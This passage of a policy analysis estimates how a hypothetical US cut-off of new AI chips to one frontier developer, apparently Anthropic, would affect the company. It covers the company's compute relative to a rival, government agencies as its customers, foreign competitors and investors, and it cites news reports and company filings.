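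Anthropic has warned investors about government pressure in general terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes it warning of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company listed the Pentagon's designation and the June export order as examples and said similar actions could follow. It expected such measures to damage its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever their outcome. A chip cut-off would therefore put some pressure on the developer as soon as it was announced, before any shortage began.

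The government would also weaken one of its own suppliers. At first, agencies could use the developer's models as before. As the shortage grew, the government would compete with paying customers for a fixed amount of capacity, and by the end of the year it would be using a model several months behind the best. That lag would matter little for routine office work but a lot for cyber defence, where jhallard thinks small advantages compound quickly. Agencies could switch to the rival's models, but they would depend on fewer suppliers.

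Foreign developers would gain some ground too. jhallard estimates that American laboratories were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026. A delay of four to seven months would use up most or all of a developer's lead that size. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster.

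The United States would lose less than the developer would. In a shortage, other developers, mostly American, would buy the chips withheld from this one, so the country could keep about the same total compute. Its leading laboratories would face somewhat less competition from each other, and some researchers might move to foreign ones. But if investors were scared off and other American developers also cut their orders, the country could lose much more than the one developer did.

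### Who would feel it first

The state would face a backlash before it gained much leverage over the developer. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and a listed company could not hide the loss of all its new chips from investors for long. Share prices would fall within hours of the news, and lenders and cloud providers would call Washington the same week. A month later, the developer would still have 92 per cent of its rival's compute.

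It could use that time to ask for an injunction, extend its leases, install every chip it had in storage and move machines between research and customers. These steps wouldn't keep it level with the rival for a year, but the cutoff might not last that long. Trump lifted the ban on ZTE after 89 days, and after the same period this developer would still be at 79 per cent of the rival's level. The government would have to maintain the cutoff for eight and a half months, despite court challenges and complaints from its own suppliers, to push the developer below half.
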